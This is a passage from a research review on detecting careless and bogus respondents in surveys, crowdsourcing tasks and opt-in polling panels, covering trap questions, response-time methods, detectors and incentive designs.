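The number of trap questions probably explains much of the difference. They appeared at random points in the questionnaire, so each had a one-in-three chance of falling in the part that a partly careless participant didn't read. Three of the six answers were forms of "agree", so a participant clicking at random would fail a trap question there half of the time. She therefore had a one-in-six chance of failing each trap question. She would pass all of them 58 per cent of the time if there were three, but only 23 per cent of the time if there were eight.

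Goldammer and colleagues recommend using at least eight. They warn that adding so many to a short questionnaire may annoy people and make them more careless.

Study 2 also differed from Study 4 in other ways. Its participants were trying not to get caught, so they may have watched for odd questions, whereas the Prolific participants knew that nothing would happen if they failed. None of the experiments varied only the number of trap questions, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra questions.

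At the same 5 per cent false-positive rate, the eight attention checks in Study 5 missed 31 per cent of fully careless people. Attention checks should be even harder than trap questions to pass by luck. Someone clicking at random will choose the required answer only one time in six, so eight checks should expose almost everyone who clicks that way. Many of the people missed must therefore have been reading well enough to notice an instruction and follow it. Trap questions look more like ordinary questions, which may be why they worked better.

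Acted carelessness may not closely resemble real carelessness, because participants were following an instruction and had no money at stake. Even the conscripts, whom the experimenters told to avoid detection, would receive their 10 Swiss francs if they were detected. They also had no chance to learn from earlier failures, unlike the regular survey-takers found in audits of online panels. The AUCs are therefore a better guide to how well minimal-effort participants can be detected than to how well strategic ones can.

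### Most of the people a detector flags may be careful

Even when a detector wrongly flags only 5 per cent of careful people, most of the people it flags can still be careful. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and 50 of them are partly careless. The combined detector from Study 2 would catch 51 per cent of those 50, or about 26 people. It would also flag 5 per cent of the 950 careful people, or about 48. Nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would therefore be careful.

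Removing everyone flagged would cut the share of careless people in the survey from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, but it would also remove 48 careful people, almost two for each careless one removed. With the three trap questions alone, the organiser would catch only six careless people and lose the same 48 careful ones.

The detector is more useful when carelessness is common. If 200 of the 1,000 people were partly careless, it would catch 102 of them and wrongly flag 40 others. The organiser could also choose a stricter cut-off. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the same combination caught 25 per cent of partly careless conscripts. In the survey with 50 careless people, it would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others.

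Removing people can also distort results when the detector has correctly identified them as careless. Ulitzsch and colleagues note that carelessness is related to education and personality, so the people who remain may differ from the population the survey is meant to describe. Removal also discards good answers. A partly careless person in these experiments answered the first 40 questions properly, and removing that person loses all 40. Some newer methods estimate when a person stops paying attention, so the analyst can keep the earlier answers and treat the later ones as missing.

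### Timing each answer separately

Researchers who study school tests have long tried to identify individual careless answers. When a test has no consequences for pupils, some make rapid guesses, answering too quickly to have considered the question. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) describes two common ways to set the response time below which an answer counts as a rapid guess. One is to use the same cut-off for every question, which ignores the fact that some questions take longer to read. The other is to plot the response times for each question, look for a peak of guesses and a peak of considered answers, and put the cut-off in the dip between them. Easy questions may have no visible dip, because even engaged pupils answer them quickly.

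Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, simulated such tests to find out how well a cut-off can work at best. They based the response times on a vocabulary test taken by 6,664 students. Engaged answers typically took 1.8 seconds. Rapid guesses typically took 0.09 seconds in simulations of pupils who didn't look at the question, and 0.67 seconds in simulations of pupils who glanced at it first.

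For each simulated question, the researchers found the cut-off that produced the fewest errors. When 10 per cent of answers were very fast guesses, the best cut-off missed 13 per cent of them. When pupils glanced at the question before guessing, it missed 56 per cent, because guessing and engaged response times overlapped so much that a quarter of the guesses took longer than a typical engaged answer. Holopainen and colleagues acknowledge that such slow guesses may not be realistic and might be better described as partial engagement.

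A higher cut-off would catch more guesses but flag more engaged answers. One method the researchers tested caught 54 per cent of the overlapping guesses but also flagged 5 per cent of engaged answers. Because engaged answers were nine times as common, they made up almost half of the answers it flagged.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the best cut-off without knowing which answers are guesses. The most reliable of the five methods fitted two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the response times. In the difficult case, it misclassified 6.7 per cent of answers, close to the minimum of 6.0 per cent. Another method looked for the response time at which answers became more accurate than chance. It set a cut-off for 14 per cent of the simulated questions that had no rapid guesses, and it can't work for opinion questions, which have no correct answers.

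### Probabilities instead of a cut-off

An analyst who has fitted the two curves doesn't need a cut-off. She can use them to calculate the probability that each answer is a guess. This approach is called a mixture model, because it treats the recorded times as a mixture of two kinds of answer. With the simulated times from the difficult case, and guesses making up 10 per cent of answers, the probabilities are:

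| Response time | Probability that the answer is a guess |
|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 95% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 7% |

A cut-off at half a second would class an answer given in 0.49 seconds as careless and one given in 0.51 seconds as careful, although the evidence about them is almost the same. With a mixture model, the analyst can give both answers about half the usual weight.

Ulitzsch and colleagues adapted a more detailed model from tests to questionnaires. In the original version, the time for an engaged answer depends on how fast the person works and how long the question takes, while the time for a guess depends on neither. The model can therefore allow for fast readers. It also estimates engagement separately for each answer, so a person who guesses at the end can still contribute her earlier answers. Unlike a search for long runs or inconsistencies, it doesn't require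 the analyst to know what pattern careless people will follow. But it assumes that they answer faster than careful people, so a careless person who waits before clicking will look engaged.

Accounting for individual guesses can change conclusions about whole groups. Welling and colleagues cite a study of PISA, the international school tests, in which boys made more rapid guesses than girls of the same ability. Correcting for this moved the gender gap in boys' favour by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science. In Welling and colleagues' own simulations, treating each rapid guess as a missing answer reduced this kind of bias well, but adjusting only for each person's overall tendency to guess was not enough.

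### Finding incoherent answers without labelled examples

*Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) tried to detect carelessness without examples of people known to be careful or careless. It used nine existing surveys with 308 to 14,765 respondents each. Its models learn how answers usually fit together, then rank people by how poorly their answers match those patterns.

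One model, an autoencoder, compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals, which is easier when the answers follow a familiar pattern. Another, a Chow–Liu tree, links each question to a closely related one and calculates how likely each person's combination of answers is. In the paper's toy example, a tall, heavy boy of 15 to 17 in high school is about 13 times as likely as a short, heavy girl of 12 to 14 in high school. A girl who truthfully gave the second set of answers would look careless. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis recommend having a person review flagged answers before discarding them.

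The Chow–Liu tree had an AUC of 0.88 on a personality survey and 0.80 on a survey of political attitudes, both of which asked several questions about each topic. On a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, it did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 for detecting people who had failed at least one attention check. Across the nine surveys, detection worked better when answers were easier to predict from one another (a correlation of 0.69). The numbers of respondents and questions had no reliable effect.

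Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis conclude that a survey's structure matters more than the model's complexity, but they used only nine surveys, and the AUC of 0.88 is based on just six people who failed the attention checks. The choice of model also mattered. The paper's abstract describes even linear models as reliable on well-structured surveys, but the linear autoencoder's AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. On the political survey it scored 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the tree.

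The low scores are hard to interpret because the researchers mostly had to use failed attention checks to decide who had been careless. The misinformation survey had four checks, and between 68 and 636 of its 853 respondents failed each one. The tree's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 depending on which check was used. When a detector and a check disagree, either could be wrong. Experiments that tell participants to answer carelessly avoid this problem, but they rely on people pretending to be careless.

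These models also treat common answer patterns as normal, so if most respondents took the same shortcut, the careful ones would look abnormal, as they do under the Dawid–Skene method. Training the autoencoder only on the 85 to 90 per cent of people whose answers it reconstructed best raised its AUC by about 0.04, but this helps only if careless people are a minority.

Ratings of chatbot answers are less closely related to one another than responses to a personality survey. Knowing which of two recipes a rater prefers is little help in predicting which of two explanations of tax law she should prefer. A company could collect some related ratings by asking several questions about the same pair of answers, but each extra question would take time the rater could have used for a new comparison.

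### Careless answers that lean in one direction

Like the low harm scores from Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistent raters, careless survey answers can push results in a particular direction. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave a paper questionnaire about sustainable development to 1,112 Turkish university students. One item was an instruction to choose "Neutral", and 126 students (11 per cent) chose something else. Of these, 97 per cent chose a form of "agree", compared with the roughly half expected if they had picked at random from the other four options.

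The effect of always agreeing depends on how the questions are worded. The questionnaire had 13 items about the economy, and agreeing with three of them indicated less awareness of sustainable development. None of the nine items about society were reversed in this way. A student who chose "agree" (4 points out of 5) every time without reading the questions would score 4.0 on society. On the economy, the three reversed items would each count as 2 points, so her average would be 3.5. She would appear more aware of social issues than economic ones.

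The results fit this explanation. Removing the 126 students raised the internal consistency of the economy items from 0.70 to 0.77 (the maximum is 1), but hardly changed it for the society items. All six reversed items in the questionnaire were among the ten most affected by careless answers. In a statistical comparison, careless students also answered systematically differently from attentive students with the same underlying attitudes, although the careless group was small and the model fitted only moderately well.

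The attention check probably makes agreeing with everything look more common among careless students than it is, because a student who always chose "Neutral" would have passed. When Ertuna and colleagues also counted students with very long runs of the same answer or very inconsistent answers as careless, the total rose from 126 to 155.

Long runs of identical answers were a stronger sign of carelessness here than in the experiments where participants were told to answer carelessly. The longest run averaged 15 answers among students who failed the check and nine among the rest. The conscripts saw one question per page and were trying to avoid detection, while the students had a printed list in front of them and no payment to lose, so they could easily and safely tick the same column all the way down.

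## Experiments on paid crowdsourcing platforms

Workers on crowdsourcing platforms have real reasons to save effort, unlike participants who rush because an experimenter told them to. But researchers have to infer carelessness from the work, for example by comparing it with experts' judgements or looking for nonsense. A worker who misunderstood the task can look the same as one who ignored it.

### Making a fake answer as much work as a real one

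Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, asked MTurk workers to rate 14 Wikipedia articles that experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated. In the first version, workers scored each article on several scales, such as accuracy and writing quality, and described in a text box what they would improve. They earned 5 cents per article.

The second version added four questions with checkable answers. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarised it.

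| | Plain form | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 210 | 277 |
| Useless written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings that took less than a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues attribute the improvement to the effort that faking required. With the plain form, a worker could click some ratings, type "None" and move on within seconds. In the second version, a worker had to look at the article to come up with believable keywords, and rating it honestly then took little extra effort. The questions also resembled what administrators consider when they judge an article, and workers could tell from them that someone might check their answers.

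Some of the improvements may be smaller than they look. Workers spent part of the extra time counting, so the extra time doesn't prove that they read more. Some of the useless answers to the plain form, such as "well written", may have been sincere. With only 14 articles, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two correlations are roughly −0.04 to 0.81 and 0.20 to 0.88, so the better match with administrators could be due to chance.

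The experimenters also ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning workers at random, so the second may have attracted different people. In the first version, eight workers produced 90 of the 123 ratings that looked invalid because of their comments or speed. If the longer form had deterred those eight, the data would have improved without anyone becoming more careful. But their absence can't explain the whole improvement, because at least 27 per cent of the other workers' ratings also looked invalid, compared with at most 9 per cent of all ratings in the second version.

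### Five kinds of worker in one survey

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to complete a survey on CrowdFlower, a service that passed tasks to many crowdsourcing sites. The 34 questions covered workers' backgrounds and two tasks they had recently completed. The survey had no time limit and included two simple attention checks.

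Only 335 workers gave flawless answers. Five experts sorted the other 665 into types, sometimes placing a worker in two types. The table gives each type's share of the 665 and the remedy the researchers propose.

| Type | Typical behaviour | Share | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Type gibberish or paste the same text everywhere | Over 70%, together with rule breakers | Automatic rejection of repeated or irrelevant text |
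| Rule breakers | Give three keywords when the question asks for five | Over 70%, together with fast deceivers | Automatic checks that an answer meets the instructions |
| Smart deceivers | Follow the format but give meaningless answers, such as "one, two, three" as keywords | About 13% | Repeating or rephrasing a question and comparing the answers |
| Honest workers caught by a check | Give good answers but fail an attention check | Over 6% | Reviewing their answers and keeping the good ones |
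| Ineligible workers | Take the survey without meeting its conditions | About 2.5% | Screening before the survey |

The attention checks were good at catching fast deceivers. Of the 432 workers who failed at least one check, nearly 60 per cent were fast deceivers. But 233 of the 568 workers who passed both checks gave flawed answers. Most of these 233 were rule breakers, and more than a fifth were smart deceivers. An organiser who relied on the checks alone would have kept about 50 smart deceivers and rejected about 40 workers whose answers were usable.

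Response time had a similar weakness, because a minimum-time rule would mostly catch the workers who were already easiest to spot. Fast deceivers finished soonest, and among workers who failed a check, those with more unacceptable answers tended to finish faster (a correlation of 0.51). Smart deceivers took longer, probably because avoiding detection takes time.

The researchers did not test the proposed remedies. Repeating a question would catch a smart deceiver who invents a new answer each time, but not one who remembers the earlier answer.

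The labels also imply more about motive than the evidence supports, as Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge. The survey was in English, and more of its workers came from India than from any other country, so some strange answers may reflect poor English. Many rule breakers began well and slipped at the fourth written answer, where the survey repeated the same three questions for a second task, which looks more like satisficing than fraud. Since everyone answered the questions in the same order, the study can't separate the effect of boredom from the difficulty of particular questions.

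### Predicting quality from clicks and scrolling

A company can also record how someone works. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged MTurk workers' clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. When tagging a photograph, a careful worker might scroll back to look at it again between tags, while a hurried one might type two tags without a pause. The researchers trained models to predict the quality of the work from these traces alone.

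| Task | Submissions | Workers | Correlation between predicted and actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out nouns from a list | 185 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Tagging images | 114 | 52 | 0.59 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 63 | 45 | 0.26 |

The traces were least informative for reading comprehension, where they accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores (0.26 squared). Comparing chatbot answers is probably more like this task than like tagging images, because most of the work is mental.

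A model that identified cheating in the tagging task was right 93 per cent of the time, but only 17 of the 114 submissions were clear cases of cheating. A model that labelled no submissions as cheating would therefore have been right 85 per cent of the time.

When the researchers also gave the model the identity of the worker who did each noun task, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.89. Since 21 people had produced all 185 submissions, the model could largely learn who was good at the task. This fits with *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which examined nine million MTurk annotations and found that workers' quality was extremely stable over long periods. A worker's past accuracy may therefore predict the quality of her work better than her behaviour on one task does. But people who do the same task for months may differ from those who quit, so this stability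 doesn't rule out the kind of decline seen within the CrowdFlower survey.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur also found that MTurk's recorded response times were unreliable. On the noun task, which took only 73 seconds, they differed from actual working time by an average of 21 seconds. Workers often accepted several tasks at once and left some waiting. In the reading task, people with larger differences between the two times made slightly more errors, but this could be due to chance.

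Activity traces are harder to fake than a long response time. The software merged continuous scrolling into a single event, so aimless scrolling would not look like a long series of actions. However, the experiment didn't pay people according to their traces, so it can't show whether the method would still work if workers had a reason to fake them. Later, *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) used traces to predict which judgements of search results are correct, and then to combine judgements and decide how many to collect.

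In the tagging experiment, the researchers asked some workers to act as clever cheaters, doing as little as they could without an inattentive employer noticing. Many still submitted acceptable tags. They may have misunderstood the request, or faking the work convincingly may have been harder than doing it honestly.

### Why time and accuracy can look unrelated

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked and corrected an AI's suggested annotations of ten tables. Correct and incorrect answers both took 55 seconds on average, and the total time someone spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy (below 0.04). Yet when the researchers divided annotation times into four groups from shortest to longest, people in the slower groups were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's mistakes.

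Both results could be right. A few people who leave the page open for an hour can hide a correlation, but they have little effect on a comparison of four groups, where they just count as slow. Also, a hard table takes everyone longer and causes more mistakes, so slow answers may be less accurate overall even if each person would do better by taking more time. When the researchers left out two unusual tables, they did find slightly lower accuracy on tables that took longer.

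Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the time themselves. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, gave workers different time limits and disabled the answer box when time ran out. They plotted how the error rate fell as the limit grew. In one example, workers made errors 95 per cent of the time with a one-second limit, but only 10 per cent with about 2.5 seconds.

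The area under this curve measures how much effort the task needs:

ETA = ∫₀^∞ e(t) dt

ETA stands for error-time area, and e(t) is the error rate at time limit t, rescaled to run from 0 (best performance) to 1 (worst). If everyone failed with less than two seconds and succeeded with more, the ETA would be two seconds. Across ten common kinds of task, such as tagging, transcription and web search, ETA closely matched how workers ranked the tasks by effort.

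The curve also shows how long a task needs, rather than how long people take. Workers with no time limit took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling mistake, but 5.5 seconds were enough for 90 per cent accuracy. At $12 an hour, 5.5 seconds of work is worth 1.8 cents. An organiser could also use the curve to set a minimum response time, below which an answer is probably a guess.

For matters of opinion, Cheng and colleagues compared each person's answer under a time limit with their answer to the same question without one. In a simple categorisation task, the two answers differed 82 per cent of the time with a half-second limit and 3 per cent with a five-second limit. Like repeated comparisons, this method can't detect shortcuts that participants share. If everyone picked the longer chatbot answer, the task would appear to need hardly any effort.

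### Letting workers see the checks

Golden questions are usually secret, but an organiser can also use them to teach. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked MTurk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried several remedies, including visible golden questions. After submitting a golden image, workers saw their boxes next to the correct ones, with a score and the number of faces they had missed. They couldn't tell beforehand which images were golden.

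The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero. A box of the right size that was a fifth of its width too far left would score 67 per cent.

| Method | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rates, for images with few or many faces | 73.7 | 183 s |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 | 227 s |
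| Low fixed pay plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 | 243 s |
| Visible golden questions | 75.5 | 168 s |
| Visible golden questions, improved version | 79.3 | 168 s |

Average pay per face was the same under the first three methods, but the two that matched pay more closely to the work did worse. The researchers suggest that workers were reluctant to put in effort for a bonus they might not receive. The bonus inequality in the theory of payment rules assumes that workers trust the company to pay.

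The results also count against using response time as a measure of quality. Visible golden questions produced better work in less time, perhaps because workers had a clearer idea of what to do. Splitting each image among several workers took more than three times as long as the ordinary method and produced no better work.

Part of the benefit seems to come from reminding workers that someone is checking. Their accuracy still declined as they worked through more images if they saw all the golden questions at the start, but it stayed steady if the questions appeared throughout the job. There was no detectable difference between warning workers who did badly and giving a bonus to workers who did well.

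The improved version added a running score at the top of the page, bonuses for accurate workers and extra golden questions after a failure. It also blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low average. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show which helped. Some of the improvement may also have come from poor workers leaving, since many people quit after a few images when given visible golden questions.

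All the workers came from a pool of more than 8,000 who had already qualified for this kind of task, so few were likely to be determined cheats. Groups of workers can learn to recognise golden questions, especially visible ones, so organisers create many of them and place them at irregular intervals.

### Pay, bonuses and screening in recent studies

Research on pay has produced conflicting results. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite early crowdsourcing studies in which higher pay didn't improve quality, and later ones in which it did when extra time or effort could improve the work. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected MTurk workers' effort and attention. Differences between tasks could explain much of the conflict, because a bonus can't do much for someone who already gets an easy question right or who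 can't tell what would earn it. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of incentives in studies of people making decisions with AI, also warns that large bonuses may not improve the work, and that their effect depends on how the organiser measures performance.

Performance is hard to measure when quality is a matter of taste. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the researchers promised story writers on Prolific a bonus based on quality, but instead of judging each story, they paid everyone the same bonus ($1 in the first study and 50 cents in the second). A promise may motivate people once, but workers who discover that everyone receives the bonus have less reason to try next time.

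In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were correct. The right verdicts were known, so the researchers could tie pay to accuracy. They could also cut pay for very short response times and for ratings that hardly varied. The rule about ratings could penalise an honest participant who thought most of the items were equally good.

*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) used a threat instead. In a pilot on Prolific, a few participants finished in as little as four minutes, although the study had taken 15 to 20 minutes in person. In a later pilot, the researchers warned participants that they would not be paid if they finished implausibly fast or failed attention checks. Such a warning could make people read more carefully, but it also lets inattentive participants know to wait before submitting.

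Organisers can also try to keep careless people out. For the study of story writers, the researchers accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific and had an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. But approval is also a proxy, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur point out that MTurk workers who cheat can keep a high approval rate by choosing tasks where employers are unlikely to reject their work. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) instead proposes a short test that resembles the real task. It also cites a review in which 55 per cent of psychology studies with online experiments did not assess the quality of their data.

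The workers may also have changed since the earlier experiments. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", to people on MTurk, Prolific and Connect. Kay concluded that researchers should not trust data from MTurk, which supplied most of the evidence on checkable questions, activity traces and visible golden questions. The form that cut useless answers to 2.5 per cent in 2008 might be much less effective on MTurk now, particularly if workers can have a language model write the keywords.

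## Audits of online opt-in survey panels

Pollsters and market researchers often buy answers from opt-in panels, whose members sign up through websites, apps or adverts and get a small reward for each survey. Some sellers run a single panel, while others are marketplaces that combine respondents from dozens of sources. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) found that more than 80 per cent of public polls tracking the American president's approval rating in 2019 used online opt-in samples.

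### Why small rewards attract people who only want to finish

When each survey pays a fixed reward, people can earn more by finishing faster or opening more accounts. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then its vice president of methods, gives the example of five automated accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, which would earn their owner $30,000 a month.

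Pew recruits its own panel by drawing home addresses at random from a list of nearly all American homes and inviting people by post, so nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Members receive an average of $11 per survey but take fewer than two surveys a month, so someone who cheated on all of them would earn about $22 a month. This makes the panel less attractive to cheats than one that pays very little per survey but offers many surveys.

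Random recruitment can also produce biased samples, because most people ignore the invitation. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, found that three address-recruited panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points, probably because politically active people are more willing to join. But across 28 topics with benchmarks from government data, these panels were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for three opt-in samples.

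### Pew's 2020 audit

Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 62,639 people in six samples. One came from a crowdsourcing site, three from opt-in panels or marketplaces, and two from address-recruited panels. The researchers classed a respondent as bogus if they did any of the following:

- gave at least two written answers that didn't match the question
- took the survey more than once
- said they lived outside the United States, although the survey was for American adults
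- gave a favourable answer to all seven questions about Donald Trump (who appeared twice), Vladimir Putin, Theresa May, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Barack Obama's health care law

By this definition, 7 per cent of the crowdsourced respondents were bogus, compared with an average of 5 per cent in the opt-in panels and 1 per cent in the address-recruited panels.

The survey also included an attention check that told people to choose "Silver". The median respondent took seven minutes, and the researchers counted anyone who took less than three as speeding. Most bogus respondents passed both checks.

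| Reason for classing the respondent as bogus | Passed attention check | Not speeding | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the survey more than once | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Approved of everything | 93% | 93% | 88% |
| Gave irrelevant written answers | 81% | 85% | 71% |
| Said they lived abroad | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| All bogus respondents | 84% | 87% | 76% |

People who took the survey repeatedly, probably for the money, were the best at passing. One person appears to have completed it four times from four internet addresses, slightly rewording the written answers each time. The researchers noticed only because they compared the text of everyone's answers.

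The published percentages imply that bogus respondents were more than ten times as likely as others to finish in under three minutes, so speeding was still evidence that a respondent was bogus. However, few people in either group finished that quickly. Raising the limit to four minutes would have caught 25 per cent of bogus respondents instead of 13 per cent, but it would also have removed about seven other people for each additional bogus one.

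### Why bogus answers can be slow

In the crowdsourced sample, bogus respondents took longer than everyone else, with a median of 701 seconds against 489. Many seem to have worked at producing acceptable answers. When asked what they would like elected leaders in Washington to get done, 117 respondents pasted in text from biographies of George Washington. They had apparently typed the question into a search engine and copied from the top results, which takes longer than writing a short answer.

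Pew Research Center also cites a 2018 TurkPrime study of crowdsourcing workers who hid their location by connecting through server farms. They took nearly twice as long as others to complete a questionnaire. TurkPrime suggested that they found English hard to read and were doing several tasks at once. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 89 per cent of these workers called it a "brinjal", the usual word in India.

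None of these explanations requires anyone to wait deliberately to pass a minimum-time check. They also help explain why response time detected carelessness poorly here but well in experiments that told participants to answer carelessly throughout. Participants in those experiments were mostly rushing, whereas Pew's definition of bogus respondents also covers people who may read every question, such as someone in another country posing as an American.

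### Answers that lean towards yes

Bogus respondents' answers leaned toward approval instead of cancelling out. Among these respondents, 78 per cent approved of Trump's performance as president and 84 per cent approved of Obama's health care law. In the address-recruited samples, only 12 per cent of people who approved of Trump also approved of the law.

The definition explains some of this, because approving of everything was one way to be classed as bogus. But people who met other criteria also leaned towards approval. Kennedy and colleagues found that, even excluding those who approved of everything, 71 per cent of respondents who gave several irrelevant written answers approved of the health care law, compared with 56 per cent of all respondents.

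Some people answered as if they were reviewing a product. When asked to name the big city nearest to where they grew up, one wrote "awesome stocking stuffers". Companies mostly use opt-in panels for market research, so respondents who want to finish quickly may assume that every survey is about a product and that praise is a safe answer. A follow-up survey showed half of the respondents the negative options first. Just as many people approved of everything, so they were not simply choosing the first option.

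Removing bogus respondents lowered the share of people who said the country was heading in the right direction by four points in the crowdsourced sample and by two in each opt-in panel. It hardly changed the answers to a question about which party people trusted more on the economy, since neither party is the obvious positive answer.

Respondents who habitually answer yes distort survey estimates most when the true figure is close to zero. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents say yes to everything. If half of honest respondents have a driving licence, the estimate will be 52.5 per cent, which is a small error. If no honest respondent has a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, the estimate will be 5 per cent, which could be mistaken for a surprising finding.

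Mercer and Lau found this pattern in questions about four government benefits, such as food stamps and unemployment compensation. Only 0.1 per cent of American adults received three or four of them in a year, but 6 to 9 per cent of respondents in the opt-in samples said they had. On average, 8 per cent of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 per cent in the address-recruited panels.

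### False claims about age and ethnicity

In the 2020 audit, 30 per cent of bogus respondents said they were Hispanic, compared with 10 per cent of all respondents. Some surely were Hispanic, but false claims concentrate errors in the groups that bogus respondents pretend to belong to. Suppose a survey has 950 honest respondents, of whom 190 are under 30, and 50 bogus ones, of whom 30 claim to be under 30. Bogus respondents then make up 5 per cent of the sample but 14 per cent of the respondents recorded as under 30.

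Errors of this kind occur in real surveys. Removing bogus respondents from the crowdsourced sample lowered Trump's approval rating by 4 points overall, but by 18 points among people who said they were Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an experiment in which 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30, and 24 per cent of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic, claimed to have a nuclear submarine licence.

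The same article examines an opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20 per cent of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its address-recruited panel the identically worded question the following month, 3 per cent of the under-30s agreed.

Claiming to be young or Hispanic may help someone qualify for more surveys, but it may also just be the easiest answer. Mercer and Lau note that their survey asked for year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top, so claiming to be older took more scrolling. Almost none of the respondents who gave their age as 65 or over habitually answered yes. But the menu probably isn't the whole explanation, because bogus respondents also tended to give young ages in the 2020 audit, which let people report any age.

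Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. This can magnify false claims. If Hispanic adults are 16 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers 1.6 times, including the answers of people who lied about being Hispanic.

### Three filters tested on the same survey

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 people, conducted in November 2024 shortly after the American presidential election. The researchers let everyone finish the survey, including people who failed a check, so they could test each filter on the same data.

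One filter consisted of four trap questions. Two asked whether respondents used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and whether they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. The other two, which came later, asked whether they had visited the International Space Station and whether they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two ever existed. Between 6 and 10 per cent of respondents said yes to each question, and 18 per cent said yes to at least one.

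Another filter was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. Sentry asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks technical details such as the respondent's device and location. Nearly half of the respondents failed, most often because of a poor written answer.

For the remaining filter, the researchers asked people for their names and home addresses to look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. About half agreed, and the researchers found 73 per cent of them. This method discards everyone else, including honest people who aren't registered to vote.

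Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer judged the filters by three indirect measures. The first was the share of people who said yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. The second was the share whose answer to an open question was irrelevant, gibberish or probably written by AI. The third was how much people's choices depended on the order of the options. For example, 43 per cent said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, compared with 34 per cent when it came second.

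| | No filter | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents remaining | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least ten of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching removed almost two-thirds of the sample and left worse data. Most of the people it removed had declined to share their name and address. Only 3 per cent of those who declined were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. The filter therefore removed many honest respondents because they were concerned about privacy. Habitual yes-sayers may also have agreed automatically, because the request was itself a yes/no question. Some bogus respondents then supplied details that matched a real voter, although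 not necessarily themselves.

Trap questions and prescreening both helped, but some of the improvement was almost guaranteed because the filters test for some of the same behavior used to measure it. A trap question about visiting the space station, for example, is bound to remove people who habitually answer yes. Sentry, the prescreening tool, also tests for habitual yes answers and includes an open question. Measures that a filter doesn't test directly provide better evidence. Trap questions reduced problematic written answers from 12 to 7 per cent, and both filters roughly halved the effect of answer order.

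Prescreening removed about 3,400 more people than the trap questions did, with similar results. These extra people may have included bogus respondents whom Mercer's measures couldn't detect, or honest people who wrote poor answers. If most of them were honest, the four trap questions were the better filter.

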